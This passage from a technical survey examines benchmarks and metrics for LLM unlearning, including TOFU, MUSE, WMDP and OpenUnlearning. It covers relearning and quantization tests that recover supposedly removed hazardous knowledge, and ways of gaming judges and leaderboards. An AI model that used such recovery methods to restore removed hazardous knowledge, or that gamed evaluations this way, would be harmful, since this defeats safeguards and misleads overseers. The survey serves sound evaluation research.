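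Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test that compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with the retain model's. A p-value below 0.05 means the test detects a difference between the two models, so a high p-value is good. The score therefore depends on the number of questions, since a test on few questions often misses real differences. Even on the smallest forget set, which has only 40 questions, none of TOFU's four bundled methods reached 0.05.

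A separate score, model utility, is the harmonic mean of nine measurements of what the model still knows about the remaining authors, real authors and the world. On the larger forget sets, some methods reached high forget quality but left the model unusable. Maini and colleagues called all four "weak methods" and hoped they would prompt better ones.

### News, novels and hazardous knowledge

In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) use real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. They too fine-tune a model on the text first, so they can train a retain model. MUSE tests whether the unlearned model can recite the text, answer questions about it or reveal that it was in the training data. It also tests how much other knowledge the model keeps, and whether a method still works with larger forget sets and repeated requests.

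To find out whether a text was in the training data, an attacker can look at how well the model predicts it. Suspiciously good predictions suggest that the model has seen the text. Suspiciously bad ones also give it away, because they suggest that someone has tried to remove it. MUSE measures the attacker's success by AUROC and computes

privacy leak = (AUROC on the unlearned model − AUROC on the retain model) / AUROC on the retain model

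A negative leak means the method removed too little, a positive one means it removed too much, and 0 is ideal. The table gives some results for the news articles, in per cent. The other columns use ROUGE, a word-overlap score, to measure how closely the model's output matches the original text or the correct answer.

| Model | Reciting the text | Questions on forget set | Privacy leak | Questions on retain set |
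|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retain model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| NPO with retain data | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |

In MUSE, the retain model scores 33.1 on questions about articles it has never seen, because a wrong answer can share words with the right one. A score of 0 is therefore worse than 33.1, even though a lower score looks like better unlearning. Gradient ascent has the smallest privacy leak of the eight methods only because it destroyed the model.

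*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced WMDP, which targets a whole field of dangerous knowledge instead of particular texts. The version that Dorna and colleagues use has 3,668 multiple-choice questions. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) gives the split as roughly 1,990 on cybersecurity, 1,270 on biology and 408 on chemistry. Unlearning methods train on related documents, not on the questions themselves. Accuracy on WMDP should fall towards 25%, the result of guessing, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, should stay the same.

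WMDP uses ordinary released models, so it has no retain model. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) prefer it in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* because the extra fine-tuning in TOFU and MUSE damages a model's general abilities before unlearning starts. That earlier damage does make it harder to measure the damage from unlearning. But without a retain model, researchers can tell only whether accuracy has reached the guessing level, not whether a method has removed too much.

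### The bundled methods

Most of the methods continue training the model with a new loss, the quantity that training minimizes. In the table, ℓ is the ordinary prediction loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The formulas omit the weights that balance the terms.

| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −ℓ(forget set) |
| Gradient difference | −ℓ(forget set) + ℓ(retain set) |
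| Refusal training | ℓ("I don't know" as the answer to forget-set questions) + ℓ(retain set) |
| NPO | (2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β) + ℓ(retain set) |
| SimNPO | (2/β) log(1 + e^δ q^β) + ℓ(retain set) |
| RMU | ‖a_forget − c·u‖² + ‖a_retain − original a_retain‖² |

TOFU's baselines include gradient ascent, gradient difference and refusal training. Gradient ascent reverses normal training, making the correct answers less likely. It's a common baseline because it's simple and many later methods build on it. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set, so comparing it with gradient ascent shows how much the retain data helps. Refusal training teaches the model to respond as a user might expect if it had forgotten something.

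Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, explain why gradient ascent ruins models. It pushes just as hard on an answer that the model has already forgotten as on one it still knows, and the model soon produces gibberish. Their method, NPO, compares the answer's current probability p with its probability before unlearning, p₀. If r = p/p₀, differentiating the first term with respect to log p gives the strength of the push:

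push = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

The push is 1 at the start, the same as in gradient ascent, and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 0.1, it is 0.67 when the answer is a thousand times less likely than at the start, and 0.18 when it is ten billion times less likely. For a 20-token answer, a ten-billion-fold drop requires only about a threefold drop in each token's probability.

Earlier methods had struggled to forget 10% of TOFU, while NPO with retain data got reasonable results when forgetting 50% or more. That made NPO an obvious method to compare with, and it was easy to adopt because it only replaces the gradient-ascent term. But NPO slows the collapse caused by gradient ascent rather than preventing it. In MUSE, NPO without retain data left the model with no utility, as gradient ascent did. Lee and colleagues stopped each run after the first pass through the data that left utility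 below the retain model's, so both methods must have collapsed within a single pass.

SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model. At the start, r is 1 for every answer, so NPO gives the same weight to answers the model has memorized and answers it has barely learned. SimNPO instead bases the weight on q, the average probability per token (a geometric mean), which gives more weight to the answers the model has learned best. The weight also falls sooner than in NPO. If q drops from 0.9 to 0.3 on a 20-token answer, NPO's weight with β = 0.1 is still about a fifth of its initial value, while SimNPO's weight with β = 4.5 and δ = 0 is about 1% of its initial value.

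RMU works on activations instead of answers. At one layer, it pushes the activations on forget-set text towards a random vector u, scaled by a constant c, and keeps those on retain-set text close to their original values. It was released with WMDP, another benchmark whose authors included their own method. Li and colleagues report results for an earlier form called CUT, whose target direction came from prompts telling the model it was a novice or an expert. On one model, CUT lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, while MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. SCRUB, the best of three rival methods on biology, lowered biology accuracy to 45.2% and MMLU to 53.7%. This was not a very demanding comparison, because SCRUB was originally a method for classifiers.

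RMU and NPO are still standard baselines. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) compares its new method with both on WMDP, but only with RMU on its larger models.

### One library for three benchmarks

Before OpenUnlearning, each benchmark had its own code, and RMU was available only for WMDP. A method's name also didn't fully specify the method. Dorna and colleagues found different formulations of NPO in the TOFU and MUSE code. Differences in formulation can greatly affect results. In the MUSE results above, adding retain data to NPO raises its utility from 0 to 40.5.

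OpenUnlearning puts nine methods, 16 metrics and all three benchmarks into one library. To add a method, a researcher writes a Python class that extends a standard training program, usually by replacing its loss function, and registers the class under a name. The researcher then puts that name and the method's settings in a short configuration file, and can run the method on any of the three benchmarks with a single command.

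Metrics also carry over between benchmarks, so TOFU now has privacy attacks like those in MUSE. The library also supplies newer models for TOFU. The smallest has 1 billion parameters, and each experiment with it takes about 15 minutes, which makes it practical to tune the baselines as well as the new method.

### A ranking that depends on the average

Dorna and colleagues used that small model to compare eight methods on TOFU's largest forget set. They combined ten metrics into three scores, each from 0 to 1. The forgetting score is high if the unlearned model can no longer produce the answers. The privacy score is high if attacks work about as well on the unlearned model as on the retain model. The utility score covers remaining knowledge and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three.

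The last two columns show the results under other rules. One leaves out privacy, as Dorna and colleagues do in an appendix, and the other takes the arithmetic mean of the same three scores.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Without privacy | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
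| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Refusal training | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Refusal training with DPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 | 0.59 |

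UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the score of the token it should forget. AltPO trains the model to prefer plausible but false answers. DPO trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, here a refusal and the true answer. The retain model's sub-scores give an overall score of 0.47, but the appendix lists 0.58, which appears to be carried over from the main ranking.

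The retain model scores only 0.31 for forgetting, because a model can predict some of an answer's wording without having seen it. Gradient difference scores 0.97, so it has over-unlearned, going far beyond removing the effect of the training data. It makes the forgotten answers so improbable that an attacker can easily spot them, which explains its privacy score of 0.003. NPO, AltPO and refusal training with DPO over-unlearn to a lesser degree, while plain refusal training removes too little.

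SimNPO's forgetting score is almost the same as the retain model's, perhaps because its push to forget weakens so early. With only one score per method, SimNPO's lead of 0.01 over RMU is too small to mean much.

If the ranking leaves out privacy, gradient difference moves from last place to first, SimNPO falls from first to sixth, and six of the eight methods beat the retain model. The aim is to behave like the retain model, so this ranking rewards over-unlearning. If the ranking keeps privacy but uses the arithmetic mean, SimNPO stays first but gradient difference comes second, because a privacy score near zero removes at most a third of the total.

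Dorna and colleagues' tuning also affected the ranking. They allowed 27 trials per method, although the settings they list add up to only 20 for gradient difference and plain refusal training, and 24 for SimNPO. They chose each method's best trial by forgetting and utility alone, because the privacy score requires a retain model, which a real developer wouldn't have. This is realistic, but it favours trials that forget too much, which the final ranking penalizes. NPO's score of 0.15 is therefore what a developer might get without checking privacy, and other settings might have scored much higher.

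### A competition with hidden forget sets

*SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of entries through a competition that drew more than 100 submissions from 24 teams. The models had to forget invented stories, invented biographies with fake personal details, and real biographies from Wikipedia. Teams developed their methods on public data and submitted code, which the organizers ran on private forget and retain sets. If the organizers had released the private data, a team could have submitted a model trained only on the retain set, which is the ceiling for unlearning methods.

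The organizers also supplied results for gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and a related method, each run with the same fixed settings. With these settings, the methods removed too much from the 7-billion-parameter model and too little from the 1-billion-parameter one, so they were weak baselines for both.

The official score was the arithmetic mean of a combined forgetting and retention score, a privacy score and accuracy on MMLU. The table shows the larger model's results, with the harmonic mean of the same scores added for comparison:

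| Team | Forgetting and retention | Privacy | MMLU | Official score | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA256 (disqualified) | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 | 0.52 |
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 | 0.65 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 | 0.12 |
| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 | 0.28 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 | 0.35 |

The organizers anticipated that a model could score well overall after losing much of its general ability, so they excluded any model that lost more than a quarter of its original MMLU accuracy. Without that rule, SHA256 would have beaten the winner, AILS-NTUA, with a model that did little better than guessing on MMLU. Scoring by harmonic mean would have kept AILS-NTUA ahead without the rule, but it would also have moved ZJUKLAB from second place to behind YNU and Mr. Snuffleupagus.

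*ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) argues that privacy attacks and word-overlap scores aren't enough to judge unlearning. The ZJUKLAB team had an obvious interest in saying so, but Dorna and colleagues tested the metrics and also found scores from privacy attacks fragile.

AILS-NTUA won with a version of gradient difference, the method that came last in OpenUnlearning. The team used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning and mixed small portions of the forget set with a much larger amount of retain data. The two evaluations used different data and scoring, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Still, gradient difference can clearly do much better than the bundled version suggests, so a method that beats the bundled version would not necessarily beat a better implementation. The winning model did lose some general ability, with MMLU accuracy falling from 0.494 to 0.443, and it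 produced garbage in response to certain prompts.

### Wrong answers and broken models

In a study that first appeared in October 2025, Fan and colleagues compared 12 unlearning methods on WMDP using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They suspected that multiple-choice accuracy overstates success, because a model can pick the wrong letter for several reasons. On one question, NPO and RMU both changed the model's choice from the correct B to D. When asked to answer freely, the NPO version repeated a meaningless string and the RMU version wrote an incoherent sentence.

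They therefore also measured how often the model's free-form answers contained the correct answer. This share was 70% for the original model, 16% after RMU, 2% after NPO and 0% after SimNPO. However, much of the apparent forgetting with NPO and similar methods came from the model losing the ability to write sensible answers. These methods also left it much worse than RMU did at following instructions and solving mathematics problems.

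Fan and colleagues say that multiple-choice tests of general knowledge hide some of this damage. In another of their experiments, NPO and RMU had nearly equal WMDP accuracy (28% and 27%) but different MMLU accuracy (46% and 60%).

They ranked the methods overall by averaging each method's ranks on forgetting and utility in both formats, and RMU balanced the two best. SimNPO was the best of the methods that push answers away from the original model, but it lost more utility than RMU for its extra forgetting, whereas on TOFU it had kept all its utility. The model and the data both differ between the two benchmarks, so the reason for the change isn't clear, but a high rank on TOFU evidently doesn't guarantee one on WMDP.

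The answer format matters most for refusal training. WMDP takes whichever of the four letters the model rates highest, so a model that would refuse in conversation can still score well. Refusal methods therefore look weak on multiple-choice tests of forgetting. When models had to write their own answers, refusal training with DPO cut the share of responses containing the correct answer from 70% to 24%. The trained model still followed instructions and solved mathematics problems about as well as the original.

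## Relearning tests inside unlearning benchmarks

A model that scores low on forget-set questions has stopped giving the answers, but the knowledge may still be in its weights. A relearning test checks for this by briefly retraining the unlearned model and asking the questions again. Suppressed knowledge tends to return quickly, sometimes after training on text that doesn't contain it, while a model that never had the knowledge has to learn it from scratch.

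*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from TOFU, in which the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti wrote "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". After unlearning, a model asked to complete a list of his books gave "Tensor Law" instead of the second title. After retraining on questions that mentioned only "Promise by the Seine", it answered "Le Petit Sultan". That title wasn't in the retraining data, so the model must have retained it after unlearning.

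### How the test developed in 2024

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, found that only one of 17 earlier papers had tested unlearning by retraining the model. They examined a public model that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The model scored 77% lower than the original model on those researchers' metric, which rewards text full of terms from the books, but it did better than the original on short trivia questions. After Lynch and colleagues retrained it on 8,000 sentences from the first three books, its score on that metric came close to the original model's.

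Hu and colleagues point out that those sentences could answer some of the test questions, so even a model that had truly forgotten the books might have improved. In their own TOFU experiment, they chose one book by each author, tested the model on its title and retrained only on questions that didn't mention it. The model recovered the title in more than 70% of cases after light unlearning, and less often after more extensive unlearning.

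Other researchers had measured how many training steps a model needs to regain forgotten facts. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that this number has no reliable baseline. If a model recovers after 50 steps, nobody can tell whether that is fast, because a model that never knew the facts would eventually learn them too. Their own test avoids the problem by retraining on some facts and testing on others:

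1. Collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts (628 questions).
4. Test it on the remaining fifth (157 questions).

Unlearning suppressed both groups in the same way, so undoing the suppression for one tends to undo it for the other. This design is cleaner because the retraining data can't teach the test answers, no matter how long the retraining lasts.

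Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. They divided each unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts from the model's ordinary training, the ratio was at least 88% for every method that left other knowledge largely intact. Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so if the original model scores 65%, a model that knows nothing gets a ratio of 38%. A ratio of 88% then means the unlearned model's accuracy is about 80% of the way from guessing to the original's.

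A control experiment used randomly generated birthdays. A model that had never seen any of them was retrained on four fifths of them and reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the fifth held out for testing. That small gain over guessing may come from reporting the best of several runs, so the retraining taught the model little or nothing about the held-out birthdays.

When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on the birthdays and then made it unlearn them, gradient difference and training on wrong answers had ratios below 35%, which is close to what guessing would give if the model had known nearly all the birthdays. RMU's ratio was still high. They warn that tests on fine-tuned facts can make unlearning look more robust than it is. They tested only one such dataset, but the warning matters for TOFU because all its facts come from fine-tuning.

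Passing the relearning test doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. An unlearning method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that relearning some wouldn't help recover the others. The test also can't cover skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts.

### Which metrics detect hidden knowledge

Relearning tests require extra computing time and access to the model's weights, so Dorna and colleagues recommend saving them for a final audit. They used relearning on a small model and TOFU's largest forget set to check which of 12 faster metrics could be trusted, but their ranking of unlearning methods doesn't include a relearning score.

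The first test of each metric is faithfulness, meaning how well it separates models that have the knowledge from models that don't. Thirty models were trained on data that included the forget-set facts, as the original questions, with reworded answers, or as biographies. Another 30 never saw those facts, and some of them trained on wrong answers or on biographies of celebrities instead. Faithfulness is the metric's AUROC for distinguishing the two groups.

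For the relearning check, they started with about 400 unlearned models. They dropped those that had lost more than 20% of their utility and, for each metric, those that it still rated as having the knowledge. They then trained each remaining model, and the retain model, on the whole forget set for one epoch (a single pass through the data) and compared the changes in score:

r = (rise in the retain model's score) / (rise in the unlearned model's score), R = min(r, 1)

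R evaluates the metric rather than the unlearning method. Suppose both models score 0.10 on a metric at first, and after training the retain model scores 0.25 and the unlearned model 0.40. Then r = 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5. The unlearned model gained twice as much from the same training, so it probably already had some of the knowledge that the metric failed to detect. If the unlearned model had risen only to 0.20, r would be 1.5 and R would be 1.

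A separate check reduces the precision of the model's weights to 4 bits each, which can also bring back suppressed knowledge. The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness, and robustness is the harmonic mean of the scores from the two checks.

| Metric | Overall | Faithfulness | 4-bit check | Relearning check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
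| Exact memorization | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Truth ratio | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| ROUGE | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Membership inference (Min-K) | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Membership inference (Min-K++) | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

Extraction strength performed best. It measures how much of an answer the model can complete word for word. If the model needs the first 15 tokens of a 20-token answer before it can produce the rest, the score is 1 − 15/20 = 0.25.

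Three of the four membership-inference metrics, which are based on privacy attacks like those in MUSE, had a faithfulness of at least 0.92, but none of the four scored above 0.61 on either robustness check. The truth ratio, on which TOFU bases its forgetting score, is the most faithful metric but the second worst on relearning. The probability of a reworded answer scores 0.98 on relearning but separates the two groups of models poorly. High robustness alone doesn't make a metric useful, because a metric that never changed would also be perfectly robust.

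Even extraction strength scored only 0.68 on relearning, so a relearning test is still necessary when extraction strength is low. These results also come from a single model with 1 billion parameters and from facts it learned through fine-tuning.

### Recovery depends on the retraining data

Fan and colleagues compared 12 methods on WMDP, retraining each unlearned model separately on the forget set and on unrelated tasks such as school mathematics. Retraining on the forget set brought back more knowledge, despite using only a twentieth as many examples. NPO held up better than RMU after this retraining, but RMU held up better after the unrelated training, as measured by multiple-choice accuracy. A benchmark with only one of these tests would therefore give a one-sided answer about which method lasts longer.

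NPO's resistance may partly reflect damage to the model, which had already lost much of its ability to write sensible answers. Some versions of these methods with added protection against retraining did better on both tests.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared how well different kinds of harmless text restore unlearned knowledge. Text on the same topic had little advantage over other text when every dataset was given the same number of training updates and recovery was measured at its peak. For the Harry Potter material, even "lorem ipsum" placeholder text worked about as well. An earlier benchmark, BLUR, had concluded that text on the same topic works best, but it trained for one epoch on datasets of different sizes, so the larger ones produced more updates. It also measured recovery only at the end of training, although recovery can peak earlier.

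They then used TOFU to test whether the form of the sentences matters more. After a model had unlearned ten authors, they asked it for each author's full name and retrained it on one of two datasets. The first had other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, and often included their names. The second had questions about the full names of different authors. In one case, after unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the first dataset recovered nothing, while retraining on the second recovered the names after a few updates. The second dataset didn't contain those names, and a model can hardly guess a full name, so this is good evidence that the model had kept them, which a relearning test using only related text would have missed.

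### Newer methods that claim slower recovery

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, found that unlearning mostly changes activations along the directions in which they vary most, and that retraining easily reverses those changes. Their technique, MCU, steers unlearning towards the other directions. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's split, including the harmless dataset of historical dates, on which the original model scored 68.4%:

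| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 33.0% | 64.3% | 56.8% |
| RMU + CIR | 30.7% | 37.4% | 57.1% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 33.7% | 57.2% |

Most of the improvement here comes from CIR, an earlier technique that filters the training updates. MCU contributed more when the same methods were used to unlearn WMDP. All three versions also lost about eight points on MMLU, from a starting score of 65.1%, though a variant built on a different method lost only about one.

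The main results don't include a model that never learned the dates. Such a model might score somewhat above 25% just from a general sense of history, so it is unclear whether the final 33.7% reflects any knowledge that survived unlearning.

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) propose FRP, which deletes weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set, and test it on TOFU with OpenUnlearning's code. For the largest forget set and the smaller of the two models, retraining on all of TOFU raised extraction strength from 0.062 to 0.121 with FRP, from 0.096 to 0.396 with NPO and from 0.056 to 0.701 with RMU. But FRP lowered the model's utility to 0.408, compared with 0.593 for the retain model.

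The comparison with NPO depends on the choice of NPO model. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues retrained a different one in the same way, and its extraction strength rose only from 0.085 to 0.137, a slightly smaller rise than FRP's. This model's utility before retraining was 0.568. In these tests, FRP clearly recovers more slowly than RMU, but its advantage over a good version of NPO is much less certain.

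### A weak test can make any method look good

The same appendix shows how much the result depends on the settings of the test. Chen and colleagues retrained the models for one epoch on all of TOFU at different learning rates, which set the size of each update. The table gives extraction strength, where lower means less recovery:

| Learning rate | Retain model | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
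| Before retraining | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 0.000005 | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| 0.00001 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 0.00002 | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.178 |
| 0.00005 | 0.135 | 0.358 | 0.270 | 0.207 |
| 0.0001 | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 |

At the lowest learning rate, relearning recovers almost nothing with any method, and RMU looks best. Doubling the rate makes RMU the worst by a wide margin. At the highest rate, the three methods look alike again, but only because the training damages every model, including the retain model, whose utility falls from 0.593 to 0.446. Switching to plain gradient descent, a simpler way of computing the updates, also recovers nothing with any method.

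The choice of retraining data matters just as much. On the larger model, RMU had an extraction strength of 0.034 after unlearning. Retraining on the retain set raised it to 0.058, and retraining on the forget set raised it to 0.075, the same score the retain model had after training on the forget set. Retraining on both sets together raised RMU's score to 0.810. A benchmark that retrained on only one of the sets would have passed a model that still had most of the knowledge.

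Chen and colleagues conclude that a relearning test is strong when it includes the forgotten examples. The amount of training probably matters too, because one epoch covers 400 questions in the forget set but 4,000 in the combined data. Yoon and colleagues found the same confounding of data with training time in BLUR. OpenUnlearning's relearning check is a single epoch on those 400 questions, though at twice the learning rate. It exposed hidden knowledge in many models, but a model that passes it may still fail a longer test.

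### Using the retain model to check the test's strength

A benchmark that includes a relearning test needs a way to show that the test is strong enough. Chen and colleagues disregard any setting in which no method's extraction strength rises by at least 0.10. This removes tests that are too weak, but whether a test is kept depends on the same methods it is supposed to evaluate. If every method had truly removed the knowledge, the rule would discard a good test.

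The retain model is a better control because it never had the knowledge. One can keep increasing the training on the forgotten material until the retain model starts to learn the answers. At that point the training can teach the facts from scratch, so it should also be enough to revive suppressed knowledge. Chen and colleagues' results for longer training, at a learning rate of 0.00001, show how this works:

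| Epochs | Retain model | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

After one epoch, the retain model has barely changed. The test already shows that RMU didn't remove the knowledge completely, but if an unlearned model had changed as little as the retain model, we couldn't tell whether the knowledge was gone or the training was too short. After five epochs, the retain model's score has doubled, so the test is clearly strong enough. FRP has gained nearly four times as much as the retain model, NPO almost five times and RMU about 14 times, so none of them removed the knowledge completely. After ten epochs, the retain model has learned so much that the comparison becomes less informative.

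Relearning results also have to include the model's score before retraining and its general ability. As a control, Chen and colleagues added random noise to a model's weights and retrained it. Its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions didn't rise, but only because the noise had hardly lowered it. In another case, NPO reduced a model's scores on both WMDP and MMLU to chance, and retraining on the retain set changed neither score. Both models would look robust if judged only by the change after retraining.

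WMDP has no retain model, so researchers who use it need substitutes. Deeb and Roger's random birthdays show how a model scores on facts it never learned. To check that their retraining was strong enough, they also built a model that they knew would still contain the facts after unlearning. They trained only the first half of its layers on birthdays, then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half. Unlearning lowered accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%. A benchmark could include a model like this among its baselines. A relearning test that failed to recover the birthdays from it would be too weak to use.

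## Overfitting to a fixed suite

A public benchmark lets researchers see how a method scores before they publish it, so scores can rise without the methods getting any better. People call this overfitting, but the word covers at least four problems. In the formal-English example they would look like this:

- Twenty researchers enter equally good methods, and the one whose answers happen to suit the 100 test questions comes first.
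- A researcher tries 30 steering strengths on the test questions and reports the best result.
- A researcher notices that the judge gives full marks to anything beginning "Dear Sir or Madam", and trains the chatbot to begin every answer that way.
- A method makes this chatbot formal on these questions, but fails on other chatbots and on longer requests.

A private test set, the usual remedy, would stop the researcher with the 30 strengths but would do little about the other cases.

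### The luckiest of many entries

Every score on a small test set is partly luck, and the highest of many scores usually belongs to a lucky entry. MIB's multiple-choice task has only 50 questions in its private test set. Suppose 20 methods all have a true accuracy of 90%. The standard error, which is the typical amount by which chance shifts a score, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 50) ≈ 0.042

The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best of the 20 methods should therefore score about 1.87 × 4.2 ≈ 8 percentage points too high, at 98%. The normal approximation overestimates this slightly because no method can score above 100%, and an exact calculation gives 97%. On MIB's larger private sets, with 1,000 questions each, the best score would be less than 2 percentage points too high.

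This assumes that each question counts once as right or wrong, that the methods are equally good and that they make independent errors. Independence is the least realistic assumption, because every entry is scored on the same 50 questions. If those questions are easy, all the scores rise together, which doesn't help one method overtake another. If the scores of every pair of entries have correlation ρ, the expected gap between the best score and the average is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

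*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, while independent errors would have given 62%. That corresponds to ρ ≈ (0.85 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.6. If the entries on MIB's 50 questions were this similar, the best would score about 0.05 too high instead of 0.08.

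The causal-variable track of the 2025 shared task received only two methods, so this kind of luck can't have done much harm there yet. It would matter more on a leaderboard with many submissions, or if one researcher submitted the same method with 20 random seeds.

### Tuning on the test questions

A researcher who sees her score can use it to decide what to enter next. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how a cheat can exploit this in a contest with yes-or-no answers. She submits many lists of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes their majority vote on each question. The vote combines the small advantage over chance that each of these lists has on the hidden questions. With 4,000 hidden answers and 400 random lists, the final entry should score about 57%, although it would get only 50% on new questions.

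If a contest has n test questions and posts the exact scores of k entries, the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n). If the participants had fixed all their entries in advance, it would grow only as √(log k / n).

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives participants less information:

1. The server keeps the best score so far.
2. When a new entry arrives, the server computes its score without showing it.
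3. If the new score beats the best by more than a fixed step, the server posts it, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it posts the old best score again.

With a step of 0.02 and a best score of 0.80, entries that score 0.81 and 0.60 both get 0.80 back. The cheat can no longer tell which of her random lists did better than chance. The worst-case error now grows as (log k / n)^(1/3), so even thousands of entries add little error if the test set is large.

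A good step size is hard to guess in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. A new entry must beat the best one by more than the standard error of the difference between them. Suppose there are 50 questions and the two entries differ on ten, with one right and the other wrong. If the new entry wins those ten by 6 to 4, it doesn't count as an improvement, but 7 to 3 does. When Blum and Hardt applied this version to 1,785 entries from a Kaggle machine learning contest, only a few places in the top ten changed.

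The basic protection weakens if a participant opens several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a bound in which the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

AI agents can now query a benchmark hundreds of times without a person's help. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had Claude agents develop models on eight datasets and told them only whether each attempt had improved on the best so far. On new data, the resulting models did as well as or slightly better than those from agents that saw exact scores.

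Bertran and colleagues also calculate how far measured accuracy could be from true accuracy, with 95% confidence, over 50 attempts. With 5,000 test examples, the margin is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh improvement. With 50 examples, the same formula gives 24 and 47 points. A test set as small as MIB's multiple-choice set is therefore unreliable even with the Ladder.

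#### How much tuning on the test set helps

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the damage this practice does by training 36,000 models on five image and language datasets. In each run, they tried 30 random hyperparameter settings and compared the one that did best on validation data with the one that did best on the test set.

Choosing settings on the test set raised accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a much smaller dataset of paraphrased sentences. The same setting won whether or not it was chosen on the test set in nearly half the CIFAR-10 runs, but in only about one in eight MRPC runs. Similarly, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, found no overfitting to validation data in about 60% of tuning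 runs.

When Fregonara and colleagues tuned every model on the test set, the rankings barely changed. The top model stayed the same on all five datasets, and on two of them one pair of adjacent models swapped places. They conclude that tuning on the test set is fairly harmless if everyone does it, and that researchers should report it openly. However, their experiment covers one random search at a time, not years of researchers learning from each other's scores.

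In benchmarks with built-in baselines, not everyone tunes in the same way. The developers tune the baselines once, while later researchers can tune their own methods on the public test set for as long as they like. On a dataset like MRPC, this extra tuning alone could give a new method a lead of a point or more.

### Less overfitting than expected on ImageNet and Kaggle

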